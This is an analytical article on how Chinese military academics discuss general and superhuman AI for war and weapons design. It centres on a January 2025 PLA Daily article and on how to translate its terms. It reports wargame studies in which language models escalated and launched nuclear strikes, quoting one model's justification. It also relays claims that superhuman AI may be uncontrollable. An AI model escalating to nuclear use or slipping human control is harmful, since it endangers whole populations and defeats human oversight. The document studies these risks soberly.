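# Chinese military academics on general and superhuman AI for weapons development

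## China's military academics and their terms for general and superhuman AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, runs its own universities, academies and research institutes. Their researchers and teachers, some in uniform and some civilian, write in military newspapers and journals about how war is changing, and artificial intelligence has been one of their main subjects since about 2017. A smaller number have written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual tasks, and superhuman AI, which would exceed humans across most of them. Some of these writers urge the PLA to study, prepare for and use such systems.

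Foreign analysts read these articles for signs of what China intends. When a professor at a Chinese military university writes that AGI will transform weapons, readers can conclude at least that the subject is open for discussion and that an editor allowed the article to be published. How much more they can conclude about China's plans depends on where the professor works and what the leadership has endorsed. It also depends on whether the Chinese term translated as "AGI" meant AGI at all, which is easy to overlook and can change the meaning of a whole article.

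### Who writes, and where they publish

The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA and sets its policy. Its science and technology commission, which is responsible for driving innovation in the forces, belonged to the PLA's armaments department until the reforms that began in 2015 made it a separate CMC body, according to Bresnick (2024) in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

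Three academic institutions answer directly to the CMC. The National Defense University educates senior officers, and teachers at its Joint Operations College and National Security College write regularly about the wars they expect. Two people from the Joint Operations College wrote the January 2025 article on AGI and war in the PLA's newspaper.

The Academy of Military Sciences is a research body that Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, calls the PLA's think-tank. It publishes *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book on how wars are changing and how to win them. According to Bresnick, the academy received orders under the reforms to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting.

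The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, specializes in engineering and is best known abroad for its Tianhe supercomputers. Its staff also write about strategy. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 PLA-linked articles, quotes Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the university, who hopes that AI will open "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". The colleges of the separate services, such as the Naval University of Engineering and the Army Infantry College, rank below these three institutions.

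The state arms companies are not part of the PLA, but they design and build its equipment, and their engineers publish in many of the same journals as military academics. Wang Li, whose 2017 article on military AI Iida discusses, worked at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state electronics firm. An engineer there is not a military academic, though foreign commentary often calls both "Chinese military experts". Bresnick's sample of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI shows how mixed that group can be. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the articles, people in the arms industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from authors who gave no affiliation, or who worked at a ministry or at companies with no clear defence link.

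*PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the newspaper of the CMC. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's ground forces, reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that the newspaper typically prints four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. Of about 370 such articles from 2023, Takagi found that 132 touched on the military use of AI, so a single *PLA Daily* article on AI is not unusual. Not all the contributors are academics, since Wang and colleagues found some from an air defence brigade and a provincial military district as well as from universities. Many of the articles they read were republished by Xinhua, the state news agency, and other Chinese news sites, so one article can look like several.

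### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers place AI in a history with three stages. The standard English translations of their names are mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). A howitzer, a gun that fires shells over a hill at targets its crew cannot see, can illustrate all three.

Wang and colleagues define mechanization as the large-scale modernization of weapons until they match those of other major militaries in number and quality. For the howitzer, this means having its own engine, tracks and armour instead of being towed by a truck. The crew still hears the target's position over a voice radio and works out the aim from maps and printed tables.

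Informatization uses information technology to collect data from the weapons that mechanization supplied and to connect those weapons to one another. The howitzer now has satellite positioning, a fire-control computer and a digital link. When a drone operator marks a target, the coordinates appear on the gun's screen. Headquarters can see where every gun is and how many shells it has left. People still decide which gun fires at which target.

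Intelligentization starts with the resulting data, which is more than any staff can read when hundreds of guns, drones and radars report at once. AI software sorts the reports, picks out likely targets and proposes which howitzer should fire first and how many rounds it should fire. If commanders allow it, the software may also aim and fire. This speeds up the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications from 2024 and 2025 put much of their emphasis on this increase in speed.

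None of this requires AGI. The howitzer would count as intelligentized with just specialised software that recognises a tank in a drone picture and ranks a list of targets. The Chinese term 智能, "intelligent", is also an everyday word, used for the "smart" in "smartphone".

The PLA took its lessons about mechanization from the Second World War and about informatization from the American campaign against Iraq in 1991 (Bassler and Noon 2021). These stages overlap, and an army can be finishing one while it begins the next. When Bassler and Noon wrote, the PLA had no agreed definition of intelligentization. Three years later, Bresnick found that it had still issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, the form of war that PLA writers expect once AI runs through weapons, command and support. He thinks the vagueness is deliberate. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*,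 a survey of 52 articles in party, government and PLA media from October 2017 to December 2020, found that most writers described this kind of war without explicitly defining it.

With no official definition, academics disagree about how much the third stage differs from the earlier ones. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University see it as a military revolution on the scale of gunpowder or the steam engine. Their colleague Li Minghai argues that the way people produce things in each age shapes how they fight, so an age in which AI takes over calculation from the human brain must bring its own kind of war. Wang Li, the arms-company author, considers intelligentization a continuation of informatization, and two authors at the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering regards AI as a kind of information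 technology but thinks it might still change war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how far it develops.

AGI could matter to that last condition. If AI remains only a better way of handling data, the continuity camp is right, and AI merely makes the howitzer quicker. The case for a revolution is much stronger if machines come to reason as broadly as people do, but Li Shijiang and colleagues do not require this in their definition. They require only that AI technologies and methods primarily support the war.

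### What Xi Jinping endorsed in 2017

China's leader, Xi Jinping, backs intelligentization, but studies in English disagree about when his support began. Takagi writes that the concept "was not mentioned at the 19th Congress in 2017" and starts the account with the party congress of October 2022, where Xi used the word three times. Bresnick writes that Xi called on the PLA in his 2017 speech to speed up intelligentization.

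The speech supports Bresnick. Xi delivered it on 18 October 2017, and Xinhua's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017) gives the whole Chinese text with an English translation. The section on the armed forces contains the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The English version has "speed up development of intelligent military". The mistake may have arisen because the word "intelligentization" doesn't appear in the English. The translators also wrote "IT application" instead of "informatization".

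The date 2019 is also cited, correctly, but for a different term. Takagi (2022) writes in an earlier article, *New Tech, New Concepts*, that the Chinese government first mentioned intelligentized warfare in 2019. This fits that year's defence white paper, which Iida quotes as saying that such warfare "is on the horizon". The white paper's term was 智能化战争, a form of war, whereas Xi's in 2017 was 军事智能化, the building of AI into the forces. Confusing the two misdates the leadership's endorsement by two years.

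The 2017 passage is nine characters in a long sentence that also covers training under combat conditions, new combat forces and joint operations. Xi did not define intelligentization, and the section on the armed forces does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The section gives dates for the wider programme but none for intelligentization. The PLA was to have basically achieved mechanization and made major progress on informatization by 2020, to have basically completed modernization by 2035, and to have become "world-class forces" by the middle of the century.

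Academics wrote about military AI before Xi spoke about it. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, a June 2017 essay on China's plans for military AI, drew on PLA academics and officers who expected AI to assist command and guide unmanned weapons. How their idea became doctrine affects how much weight an academic article deserves today. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) observed that Chinese debate over an intelligent army suddenly became active after Xi's speech. In 2020 Xi set out mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as the steps toward a world-class military, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 required the PLA to develop all three together.

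Since October 2017, PLA academics who argue for intelligentization have been elaborating an official line. They cannot claim official backing as easily when they argue for AGI, because Xi's phrase covers military AI of any kind, including the target-sorting software in the howitzer's network, and contains nothing about machines that equal or exceed human beings.

### The words for general and superhuman AI

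Chinese has several terms for levels of AI, and the differences between them are less settled than a dictionary suggests.

| Chinese term | Word for word | What writers usually mean |
|---|---|---|
| 弱人工智能 | weak AI | AI that does particular tasks and has no general understanding |
| 专用人工智能 | special-purpose AI | AI for one task or field; in practice much the same as weak AI |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | AI at the human level, sometimes with the suggestion of a mind |
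| 通用人工智能 | general-use AI | either AGI or general-purpose AI |
| 超人工智能 | super-AI | superhuman AI |
| 超级智能 | superintelligence | superhuman AI, or loosely any very capable system |

The philosopher John Searle used the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. Most writers on technology now use it for a level of ability, but some still use the older sense. A Chinese author who doubts that 强人工智能 ("strong AI") is possible may therefore be doubting machine consciousness, which would remain an open question even if a machine could equal a staff officer at every intellectual task.

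The terms for superhuman AI look clearer. Both correspond to what English-language writers call artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The words "across most intellectual tasks" exclude machines that beat people only at a single task, as chess programs have long done. PLA authors do not always make this distinction. Takagi describes articles from 2023 that cite a model's scores in American examinations, including a bar exam score higher than those of 90 percent of candidates, and then suggest that AI may well surpass most commanders. Such scores do not show whether the same system could run a campaign against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, a difficulty that other *PLA Daily* authors in the same survey raised.

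通用人工智能 is the hardest of these terms to interpret, partly because of its grammar. In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the breadth of the intelligence. In Chinese, 通用 ("general") comes before the whole compound for "artificial intelligence", so the natural reading is AI for general use. The PLA uses the word in a similar way when it calls equipment shared by several services 通用装备, or general-purpose equipment. But Chinese writers also adopted 通用人工智能 as the translation of AGI, so the term has two meanings. General-purpose AI is AI that can be used for many tasks, with no claim that it matches a human being. Today's large language models fit that description because they can write, answer questions and produce code.

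One article uses 通用 ("general") in both senses. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys generative AI in China and the United States for a Chinese automation journal. It is a civilian article and does not discuss weapons design, though one of its thirteen authors works at the National University of Defense Technology. Where 通用人工智能 first appears, the article gives the English term and the acronym AGI beside it, and it treats generative AI as one important route towards AGI, so the term refers to a future goal. A few pages later, the article describes the first version of Wenxin, a language model that the Chinese company Baidu released in 2019, as a 通用大模型 (general-purpose large model), and distinguishes such models from those for a single industry such as medicine or finance. Here 通用 means "not tied to one industry" rather than "general"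 in the strong sense, since a 2019 language model was not AGI.

The two readings of 通用人工智能 have very different implications for weapons. If an author recommends that the PLA bring 通用人工智能 into missile design, this could mean that engineers should use chatbots and coding assistants that anyone can buy, or that the PLA should prepare for a machine that does the engineers' work as well as they do.

### How to tell which meaning a writer intends

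Three questions settle most cases.

1. Does the author use the English acronym AGI?
2. Does the author say that the system would reach or exceed human ability?
3. Does the author contrast the term with specialised AI (专用人工智能 or 弱人工智能)?

A statement about human ability is the best evidence of which meaning an author intends, because human ability separates the two meanings. An author who writes that the system will think, learn and decide as well as a person is describing AGI, whatever term they use. The acronym "AGI" is good evidence in a newspaper, where an author doesn't need English and must have chosen to use it. It is weaker evidence in academic journals. Many of them print an English abstract and keywords, and a translator may supply "artificial general intelligence" as the standard translation.

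The contrast with specialised AI is the weakest of the three when it stands alone, because both AGI and general-purpose AI can be contrasted with specialised AI. The form of the contrast helps. If a paper describes a progression from specialised systems to 通用人工智能 and then to superhuman AI, the term means AGI. If a paper compares kinds of product, as Miao and colleagues do when they sort models by industry, the term means general-purpose AI.

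Two invented sentences show the test at work. No Chinese author wrote either of them.

Invented sentence A: 应加快通用人工智能在装备维修中的应用。 ("We should speed up the use of 通用人工智能 in equipment maintenance.")

Invented sentence B: 与专用人工智能不同,通用人工智能(AGI)将在多数任务上达到人类水平,并能自主设计武器。 ("Unlike specialised AI, 通用人工智能 (AGI) will reach the human level in most tasks and will be able to design weapons on its own.")

Sentence A has no acronym, no mention of human ability and no contrast, and existing software can help with the task it describes. "General-purpose AI" is therefore the right translation, and a headline saying that the PLA wants AGI to repair its tanks would be wrong. Sentence B has all three signs, and its claim about human-level performance would be enough on its own. Real sentences often have only some of these signs. An author may use the acronym once in an opening line and then spend the article on chatbots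 for logistics, in which case the tasks described are a better guide than the label. Where the signs conflict or are missing, the cautious course is to leave the term in Chinese or translate it as "general-purpose AI", which claims less.

A search for the term will also miss some relevant passages. In a *PLA Daily* article of January 2019, which Iida summarises, Li Minghai expected that with further advances in neural networks, AI could deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Li called this "neural network decisions", and Iida's summary does not use "general" or "superhuman" to describe it. A machine that could do this would need abilities close to those of AGI, but a reader would find the passage only by asking the question about human ability.

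## The January 2025 PLA Daily article on AGI and war

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* devoted all of page seven to "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the Joint Operations College at the National Defense University. They consider how war would change if machines matched human intelligence, and expect AGI to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They also think it could tempt countries to attack first, and they doubt that people could control it.

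The article appeared on the PLA's news site, and Xinhua and other Chinese outlets reposted it, but it drew little attention abroad. Morris and Gao (2025) summarised its passage on deterrence that March in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. A full English translation with notes, made with AI assistance and edited by the translator, came out only in 2026.

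The article ran as a regular instalment of a column on intelligentized warfare in the newspaper's Military Forum section (军事论坛). The column had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. An editor's note introduces the article, and the column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, adds a short afterword.

### Hu Xiaofeng and computer wargaming

Hu, a professor who held the rank of major general, is the better known of the two authors and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. In a computer wargame, officers on opposing sides command an imaginary campaign and software works out the results. According to War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, PLA staff colleges and regional headquarters once ran separate wargaming centres whose games had little in common. In 1997 Hu moved from the National University of Defense Technology to the National Defense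 University to take charge of the work, reportedly on the orders of the CMC. According to Kania (2019), Hu began trying to introduce computer wargaming through the university in 2007, and its first system was launched in about 2014. Xi Jinping signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation.

Hu's technical papers deal with how far a computer can imitate war. *Wargaming* (Hu and Luo, 2016) recommended wargames as an aid to decisions about complex systems. *Intelligent Wargaming System* (Hu and Qi, 2021) argued that the next generation of wargames should be intelligent, and that the main difficulties lie in modelling cognition, the way commanders perceive and decide. Hu came to AGI as an engineer who had worked on putting commanders' thinking into software, and this experience lends some weight to the article's doubts about what machines can learn about war.

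### From faster weapons to striking first

Rong and Hu arrange the article as five questions. They ask whether AGI is merely an enabling technology, whether it will make war disappear, whether it will be the ultimate deterrent, whether it will change the nature of war, and whether it will overturn the theory of war. Their argument about weapons is in the answers to the first two. They don't set it out as a chain, but put together it runs like this:

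1. AGI does more than improve the weapons an army already has.
2. Its largest effect is to speed up science and technology.
3. Autonomous weapons gain speed and numbers, which makes attack strong and defence hard.
4. When attack has the advantage, the best defence is to strike first.
5. AGI is easy to use and to fit to weapons, so it will spread, and some countries will field weapons that are not ready.

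Rong and Hu report that many people see large AI models as "enabling" (赋能), the usual word in Chinese economic policy for technology that upgrades what already exists. On that view, the models will make weapons smarter without causing a military revolution, and hopes for them may prove exaggerated, as hopes for cyberweapons did. Rong and Hu reply that AGI's disruptiveness is "entirely different" (完全不同). They support this partly with a list of current military uses of AI, covering autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, decision-making, training and logistics. It is hard to see how the list helps them, because armies have always analysed intelligence and moved supplies, and software that does these jobs better is what the sceptics mean by enabling.

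Rong and Hu also don't explain why AGI would revolutionize war when cyberweapons did not. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, disagrees with them and expects AGI to follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" innovations (those that do not work by physical force). Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is closer to their view and thinks AGI would probably give the country that developed it military advantages. But such advantages would be much less than a revolution, which Rong and Hu assert more than they argue for.

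Rong and Hu make their claim about science and technology in one sentence. They introduce it with "more importantly", ranking it above anything AGI does on the battlefield, but they give no argument for it and name no field of research or resulting weapon. The claim may well be right. Two Western specialists, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* and the former Pentagon official Mike Horowitz, discussed the same possibility in Lawfare's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. But a new explosive or radar would still have to be tested, funded and manufactured before any unit could use it, and those steps may not speed up when discovery does.

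Rong and Hu only briefly explain why attack would have the advantage. They expect AGI to improve autonomous weapons across the board, and think the weapons' speed and ability to operate in swarms will make them 攻强守难, strong in attack and hard to defend against. A large swarm can overwhelm a defence that has a limited number of missiles. But Rong and Hu do not consider that a defender can also have swarms. If AGI makes a thousand attacking drones cheap and quick, it might do the same for a thousand interceptors, which the defender does not have to fly as far.

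They then move from the advantage of attack to the advantage of attacking first, which is different. Suppose two countries have 100 missile launchers each and neither can stop a missile in flight. If the launchers stand in the open, the country that fires first might destroy 90 of the other's, so waiting is dangerous. If the launchers are well hidden, a first strike might destroy only ten, and the other country can fire back with the remaining 90. Attack beats defence equally in both cases, but firing first is worthwhile only when the launchers are in the open.

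Rong and Hu's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that AGI weapons could find and destroy enough of an enemy's forces to prevent serious retaliation. Their own example of the ultimate deterrent, nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction, shows why this premise matters. Each side can devastate the other, but neither gains by striking first as long as enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate.

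A 2020 commentary in the same section of PLA Daily partly fills the gap. It argues that AI shortens the process of deciding on war, so an opponent has less time to react, and the fear of being caught passive makes pre-emption more attractive. This danger comes from the lack of time, so it exists even where attack has no general advantage over defence.

Chinese civilian scholars disagree about the danger. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on strategic stability, Ding and Jiang (2025) warn that American military AI could lead to pre-emptive nuclear strikes. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020) expect AI to strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers and leave nuclear stability intact. They argue that AI lets forces operate as decentralised networks that keep changing shape and are more likely to survive an attack. If they are right, a first strike would achieve less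 than Rong and Hu suppose.

Rong and Hu describe striking first as a danger and do not recommend that China do it. They bring it up to explain why AGI would not end war. They say AGI would upset the balance between attack and defence, raise the risk of war and create new security dilemmas, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe.

As evidence that weapons will spread, they point out that the use of drones in recent limited wars has already led many small and medium-sized countries to start buying drones in large quantities. They expect something similar with AGI because its threshold for use is lower than that of nuclear, biological and chemical technologies. Since countries differ in technical ability, some will probably field immature weapons. According to the 2020 commentary in PLA Daily, the great powers will also accept systems they know to be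 unreliable, because none of them dares to fall behind.

This is the best supported of the five steps, but the comparison with drones has a weakness. A small country can buy a drone off the shelf, but AGI might be extremely hard to build even if it is easy to use. In that case, its spread would depend on whether the few countries or companies that had it sold it, gave it away or let others steal it.

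### Overconfidence, authority to fire and loss of control

Rong and Hu also give a warning that does not depend on this chain. They take from the historian Geoffrey Blainey the idea that wars break out when countries misjudge each other's strength or will, and they accept that AGI would prevent many of these misjudgements if it supplied accurate intelligence. But they argue that some wars have other causes, and that AGI could thicken the "artificial intelligence fog" because it is unpredictable and opaque and nobody has practical experience of using it.

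Rong and Hu add that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people may leave its users blindly overconfident. Leaders who trust its predictions might take a desperate gamble (铤而走险). They credit this point to "some scholars" without naming them. This risk doesn't require AGI. A commander could also put too much faith in software that only ranks targets, especially if it has a good record.

The article's passage on deterrence is based on "human nature" (人性), which it uses to mean the product of culture, history, behaviour and values. It argues that AGI acts fast and decisively but has no empathy, and so leaves rivals very little room to manoeuvre to avoid a war. It also presents a dilemma in which AGI loses much of its power to deter if people keep the authority to fire, but machines decide who lives and dies if people hand that authority over.

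The first half of the dilemma holds only if deterrence comes mainly from speed. A slower system that an enemy could not disable would also deter, as hidden missile launchers do. There are also options between full human oversight and complete autonomy, the only two that Rong and Hu mention. For example, a navy could let software fire at missiles that are about to hit a ship and still require an officer's order for an attack on a city.

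Morris and Gao compare this passage with a more hopeful article by two other PLA-affiliated researchers, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who argue that AI can strengthen deterrence through better perception, clearer signals and faster decisions. But Zhang and Du share some of the worry, accepting that opaque systems could make it hard for rivals to judge each other's real capabilities and that weapons with AI could favour pre-emption in a crisis.

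Rong and Hu then consider AGI that surpasses people, or superhuman AI. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They add that some research teams, again unnamed, believe people may be unable to supervise such a system. They ask whether humans could truly control it, and leave the question for "deep reflection".

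Rong and Hu write nothing more about loss of control, and they don't argue for their claim. Hinton's remark is an observation about the past, and they don't discuss how control might fail or how engineers might keep it. Still, two authors from the National Defense University told PLA readers, without reassurance, that superhuman AI might be uncontrollable.

Later, the article argues that AI must stay under human control, though its main reason does not fit this fear. The reason is that someone might misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse. That danger comes from people, so leaving people in charge does not remove it. The article's better reason is that humans train AI, so it will always carry some bias and need human oversight. The article also calls for AI to be "aligned" with human values.

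### The wargame study behind the nuclear warning

Rong and Hu support the warning about authority to fire by citing wargame research at "Cornell University" in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. The study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Its six authors worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, and none gave Cornell as an affiliation. Cornell hosts the online archive where they posted the paper, and press reports often called it "a Cornell study" as a result. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) is their summary for policymakers.

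Rivera and colleagues built a game with eight imaginary countries, loosely based on real ones and named after colours. One language model played all eight. Each game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and on every turn each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 games in all. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the third, which they called neutral, with no incident.

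"Neutral" therefore described the opening situation. The researchers did not tell the models to be neutral, and even in this scenario they gave some countries the aim of changing the world order and others the aim of preserving it. Rong and Hu's phrase "neutral posture" obscures this. Morris and Gao, who repeat the Cornell attribution, go further and describe the models as "programmed to act neutrally".

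Nuclear attacks made up the following share of all the actions that each model took:

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attack in any of their 60 games. GPT-4-Base launched by far the most, and once justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." It was a raw version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of models in use. The percentages for GPT-3.5 are small, but each game contained hundreds of actions, and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks a game from a neutral start.

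The word "suddenly" is partly accurate. The researchers scored each country's actions for severity, from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average score rose by more than half in a single turn. All five models escalated at the start and tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and warned that different instructions might have changed the results.

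The study supported a narrower claim than the January 2025 *PLA Daily* article made. It found that some language models from 2023 occasionally used nuclear weapons in a simplified game, and that two of the five never did.

Later results look worse. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes an experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor there, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the games. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games, and in 21 games no model chose any of the eight de-escalation options. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Payne's games simulated nuclear crises and a third of the earlier ones began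 in peace. But the concern remains with newer models, and more evidence supports Rong and Hu's reluctance to hand over the authority to fire now than when they wrote.

### What Rong and Hu mean by AGI

The article appears to be about AGI in the full sense. Rong and Hu start with the term 通用人工智能, which can also mean general-purpose AI, put the English acronym beside it, and then write only "AGI". The editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu write of AGI's "arrival" as still to come, and the people whose view they dispute treat today's large models as a foretaste of it.

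Yet in the part on the nature of war, Rong and Hu call large language models "a representative form of AGI". Such models were already in everyday use in January 2025, but few people thought they matched humans across most intellectual tasks. The remark is hard to dismiss as a slip, because the rest of the article doesn't distinguish existing AI from AGI either. The wargame it cites as a warning about AGI tested chatbots from 2023. Rong and Hu also write that AGI could make up battlefield information, spread deepfakes and shape public opinion before a war, and that early signs of this have already appeared in recent conflicts.

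Rong and Hu take a similar view of military theory. They report that people have fed classic works of philosophy, history and economics into language models and received analysis with some originality, which has led some to wonder whether AGI could rebuild the theory of war. Rong and Hu expect some improvement at most because, they argue, the science of war is practical as well as theoretical and AGI is fundamentally incapable of the practical side (实践性). That may be true of a chatbot, but it is an odd claim about a machine on a par with humans, who do learn the practical side of war. Officers learn a good deal of it in peacetime, from exercises and from the kind of wargames that Hu designed.

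Most of the text makes sense if Rong and Hu have a future system in mind and use current language models as evidence of what it will be like, without marking where they switch between the two. The sentences on faster science and autonomous weapons are about the future system. Those on deepfakes and the rewriting of theory could be about software that anyone could use in 2025. Anyone quoting the article on "AGI" therefore needs to check which of the two a sentence describes.

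### What they ask the PLA to do

Rong and Hu make their first recommendation at the end of the part on enabling technology, where they write that future operations must treat AGI as a priority and pay particular attention to the changes it may bring. The others are in the last paragraph, where they want the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, understand the concept, study it deeply and strengthen oversight. They say the priorities for the period ahead should be how to cooperate with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with it. Their word for that strike, 突袭, is a military term for a sudden attack, so they mean an assault rather than a rival's unexpected breakthrough in a laboratory.

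They do not ask for a programme to build AGI. They propose no budget, organisation or deadline, and no weapon for the PLA to design with AGI's help. The word "cooperate" suggests that they expect the PLA to have such a system one day, but they do not say who would make it. They present the adversary's surprise strike as something to guard against and do not propose a Chinese one.

How much the PLA could do in response to the requests depends on what "AGI" refers to. If language models count, the PLA could begin to "study it deeply" at once with existing software. If AGI means a machine that equals people, the PLA would be preparing for something that did not yet exist, and could at most follow the research, run wargames and think about rules for control.

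Ye Chaoyang's afterword adds a caution about timing. It cites Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Ye writes that people on the road from weak AI to strong AI keep believing they have covered 90 percent of the distance, then find they have barely passed 10 percent. Ye still expects the initiative in war to go to whoever sees most clearly where the technology is heading. Neither the article nor the afterword gives a date for AGI.

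## The case for using general and superhuman AI to develop weapons

Rong and Hu remark that AGI would speed up science, which is the best reason for a weapons developer to want it. Using AGI in laboratories could give an army better versions of everything it uses, from radios to armour, before its rivals get theirs, whereas putting AGI inside a missile would at most improve the missile.

Few of the Chinese military texts known to foreign analysts explicitly call for using general or superhuman AI to develop weapons. Rong and Hu come closest in their article, but they ask the PLA to study AGI without proposing that AGI design anything. The true number may be higher, because foreign analysts have read only samples of a large literature, such as Bresnick's or the 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used to study what Chinese experts expect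 AI to do for future weapons. Still, several texts that seem to call for AI-designed weapons are about something else.

### Three jobs for AI

AI can work inside a weapon, help engineers design one, or do the research itself. Writers on military AI often conflate these uses, although only the last is likely to need AGI.

Most PLA writing on AI and weapons concerns software in the weapon or the command system that directs it. Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) found that the weapons China described as "autonomous" (自主) or "intelligentized" built on its existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles. The PLA writers in Iida's study expect AI to improve drones so much that drones will do most of the fighting at the front while people move to the rear.

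Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a system that Norinco, a state arms company, showed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The system sends out drones, tracks targets, plans strikes and distributes firing information, and the company's video showed it doing almost everything by itself except giving the command to fire. PLA researchers writing in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main school, went a little further and expected AI to make some complex tactical decisions independently, according to Liu's *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat*.

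This is separate from how the weapon was designed. Engineers may use no AI to design a drone that chooses its own route, but use it to shape a propeller, which contains no software.

Researchers at Chongqing University recently described ChatBearing, an AI system that helps engineers choose bearings, in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defence engineering journal. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a Mexican university's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report from May 2026, explains how it works. A language model takes the engineer's requirements and uses calculation tools and a database of thousands of bearings to work out the loads, select a bearing and predict how long it will last. It also corrects its own errors. The process takes less than three minutes instead of several hours, and the bearings weigh less in total. The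 researchers tried the system on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric car drivetrains.

An AI that worked as a researcher would choose the question, propose an explanation, design the experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. If an engineer asked it for a bearing, it might conclude that the gearbox was a mistake and develop a different drive. Rong and Hu presumably have something like this in mind, since they expect faster science to have "enormous disruptive results", and selecting standard parts more quickly would hardly produce those.

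Some headlines overstate what the AI does. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* describes a Chinese team, led by a veteran weapons adviser, whose system trains itself to get better at analysing wind-tunnel experiments. This helps engineers but is far from replacing them. Similarly, the summary of ChatBearing has a headline about the speed of weapons development, although the story is about bearings.

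Military academics also blur the distinction between using AI to design weapons and using AI in the weapons themselves. Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, expects AI to upgrade the entire military chain, according to China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*. That phrase is broad enough to cover both uses, so readers looking for a reference to AI-designed weapons can read one into it.

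### What Chinese authors have asked for

Rong and Hu come closest to naming a product of AGI when they discuss the technology's spread. In the English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, they expect the "low-cost equipment and technologies that AGI enables" to stimulate a new arms race. They don't explain whether AGI would lower the equipment's cost by designing it or would only operate it. The translator comments that the article had no visible follow-on. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned instead to practical matters, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

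A partial exception comes from Sun Bolin, a major general born in 1936 and a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences who once headed its institute for operations research, the mathematics of planning. *Artificial Intelligence Technology, a Powerful Weapon for Strengthening the Military* (Sun, 2026) is a survey of military AI published in a civilian automation journal. AGI appears only in the conclusion, where Sun asks how it will affect war and whether it will change war's violent character.

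The passage in which Sun raises these questions follows the *PLA Daily* editor's note on Rong and Hu's article, and then Ye Chaoyang's afterword, almost sentence by sentence. Sun lists the article among the references, but cites it when defining combat robots. Sun's text is therefore not independent of Rong and Hu's article as evidence that PLA writers take AGI seriously.

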